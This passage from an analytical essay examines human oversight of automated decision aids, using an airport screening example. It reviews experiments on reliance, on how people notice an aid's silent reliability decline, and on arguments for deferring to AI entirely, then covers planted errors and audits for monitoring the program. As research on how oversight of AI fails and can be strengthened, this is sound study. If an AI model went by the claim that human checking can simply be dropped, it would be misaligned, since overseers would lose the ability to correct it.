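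Some participants learned the detector's overall accuracy. Others learned its hit rate (the share of threats it flags) and correct-rejection rate (the share of safe scenes it leaves alone). The rest learned its predictive values, which are the shares of its alerts and of its silences that are right. The weaker of the two detectors had an overall accuracy of 74%, a hit rate of 87%, and predictive values of 54% for an alert and 92% for silence.

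| Information about the detector | Silences that participants did not check (weaker detector) | Silences that participants did not check (stronger detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% |

People who knew the predictive values spent less time checking for threats when the detector was silent, and its silence was nearly always correct. People who knew either the predictive values or the overall accuracy steered better and had higher total scores than those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they detected threats, so the information helped people direct their attention without making them better at finding the detector's errors.

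Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if a detector is right 92% of the time when it stays silent, its user should leave 92% of those silences unchecked. However, users do not know which 8% are wrong. If all silences look equally trustworthy, checking is worthwhile either every time or never, depending on the harm from missing a threat and from interrupting steering. The ideal rate of reliance could therefore be 0% or 100%.

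Giving the same figures to officers at the checkpoint could be dangerous. In the earlier example, the program boxes 90% of weapons and 5% of harmless bags, and one bag in a thousand contains a weapon. About 99.99% of the bags without a box are therefore harmless. An officer who hears this might reasonably stop looking at them, even though they contain one in ten of the weapons.

Predictive values for the officer's own decisions would also make her checking look better than it is. In the running example, about 96% of the recommendations she accepts are right, even though she misses more than a third of the program's errors. She needs her detection rate to judge how much she can rely on her own checking. That rate is a hit rate, the kind of figure that helped people least in the drone experiment, but the participants there had a different task. They had to decide whether to believe a particular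 alert or silence, and a hit rate is awkward to use for that.

### Noticing that the aid has become worse

Published figures go out of date when the program or the bags change. An employer might hope that officers will notice and report a decline. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%. After a training phase, it either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button when they thought it had fallen.

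The researchers estimated that half of such reports would come within 40 decisions if either aid lost about 10 points. For half to come within 100 decisions, the loss had to be 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90% and 2.5 points for the one that started at 75%. So people eventually noticed modest declines, even though most of the evidence came from scattered errors.

People's reports of a decline were more informative for the 90% aid than for the 75% aid, even though the 75% aid had the lower figure. According to the fitted curves, when there had been no decline, a typical participant still had a 31% chance of reporting one within 100 decisions for the 75% aid, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. A true loss of 5 points raised these chances by 37 points, to 68%, for the 75% aid and by 46 points, to 55%, for the 90% aid. People waited for more evidence before reporting a decline in the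 better aid.

These participants knew that the aid might become less reliable and that they were supposed to watch for it. The officer has other work to do, and she sees only the errors she catches. Suppose her program's reliability falls from 90% to 85%, adding 50 errors per 1,000 recommendations. If all the new errors are easy, her catches rise from 65 to about 112, and she will surely complain. If they are all hard, her catches rise only to 75, which looks to her like ordinary variation, even though her detection rate has fallen from 65% to 50%.

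Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, so that people can connect scattered errors. A summary of only the errors officers have caught would not show most of a decline in the program's performance on hard cases. The summary would also have to include results from audits or planted errors, and the employer would have to add new planted errors when the program began to fail in new ways.

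### Deferring to the aid in advance

All these measures assume that a person should remain responsible for accepting or overriding each output. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, disputes this. He argues that human oversight is worthwhile only if people are good at it, and that they are not, because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who recognise this limitation should commit themselves in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they don't, he argues, third parties may make the commitment for them. The conclusion applies to only some situations.

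The over-confidence hypothesis resembles Himmelreich's argument and could give one reason for its premise. An officer who remembers dozens of successful overrides may treat a difficult image as another easy one. But Himmelreich is concerned with a different error, in which people reject correct advice, as when the program boxed the weapon and the officer's colleague took it for an umbrella handle. Deferring to the program would have prevented that mistake but would not have stopped the edge-on knife, because the program missed the knife too.

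The evidence for the premise is mixed. In the experiment in *Leaving money on the table*, people fell furthest short of the ideal on hard tasks. This supports the premise only weakly, because they could have done so without mistaking hard cases for easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people chose to use AI on 57% of difficult tasks and 38% of easy ones. They evidently noticed some difference in difficulty, which counts against a general form of the premise. However, choosing to consult an AI is not the same as following its advice after forming their own opinion.

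The comparison to Odysseus also has a practical problem, because he knew in advance when he would reach the Sirens, whereas the officer does not know which bag will contain the disguised weapon. If she mistakes hard cases for easy ones, she can't follow a rule to defer on the hard ones. The commitment would have to cover every bag, or someone else would have to identify the hard cases by a rule that doesn't depend on her judgement.

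Deference also requires an aid known to be better than the person on the cases in question. The students who chose vehicles were right in about 86% of missions with the detailed display, while the aid alone was right in 75%, so always deferring would have lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. If the officer at the checkpoint also makes 18 wrong overrides, deferring on every bag would prevent those but leave the 65 errors she catches uncorrected. Himmelreich's proposal is more persuasive for tasks such as the quality inspection in Berlin and Tel Aviv, where students did worse with a strong alarm system than the system did alone.

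According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), people also need practice to stay competent at overseeing AI, and AI now does the work that used to provide it. Officers who always deferred would gradually get worse at finding weapons, which would make deference look wiser each year. They would no longer catch the program's errors, and those catches now give some warning when it is failing.

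The law may not permit full deference either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act calls for human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, and that the General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing. These rules don't establish that the supervision works. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that oversight can become an illusion of control, but proposes keeping it while relying less on people to approve outputs as they arrive. Planting errors and auditing samples would fit that approach, since they let people supervise the program without depending on what one officer notices in one image.

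### Assigning cases by measured accuracy

An employer can find out who does best on each kind of case instead of always deferring to the program. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 bags in the running example have plain images and 200 have cluttered ones. All 60 easy errors are on plain images, and all 40 hard ones are on cluttered images. Four of the officer's 18 wrong overrides are on plain images and 14 are on cluttered ones. Suppose also that without the program, she would correctly judge 96% of the bags with plain images and 70% of those with cluttered ones.

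| Who decides | Plain images | Cluttered images | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 92.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| The officer alone | 96.0% | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| The officer, with the program's advice | 99.1% | 77.0% | 94.7% |
| The officer with advice on plain images, the program alone on cluttered ones | 99.1% | 80.0% | 95.3% |

On these figures, the best policy is to let the officer check the program on plain images and to follow the program on cluttered ones. Finding this policy requires measuring the officer and the program together as well as separately. If the employer had measured them only separately, it would have had the officer check plain bags without the program's advice, and total accuracy would have been lower, at 92.8%. In the radiology experiment, however, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve accuracy on average, so the researchers favoured sending most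 cases to either the radiologist or the AI.

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally serious. On cluttered images, deferring prevents 14 wrong overrides but lets through eight errors that the officer would have caught. Let e be the program's error rate on these images, D the officer's detection rate, and F the share of correct outputs that she overrides. Deferring is better only if

(1 − e) × F × (cost of a wrong override) > e × D × (cost of an uncaught error).

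Here e is 0.2, D is 0.2 and F is 0.0875, so the officer's checking does more harm than good only if an uncaught error is less than 1.75 times as harmful as a wrong override. If the eight errors she caught were missed weapons and the 14 wrong overrides were harmless bags she opened unnecessarily, she should keep checking despite her poor detection rate.

The difference between 80% and 77% is also hard to establish. The employer would need to know the contents of more than 900 cluttered bags to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. With a smaller sample, the employer might assign cluttered bags to officers or the program, whichever did better in the test by chance. Each update to the program can change the result, so the employer would need to keep sending some cluttered bags to officers and opening a random sample of the rest.
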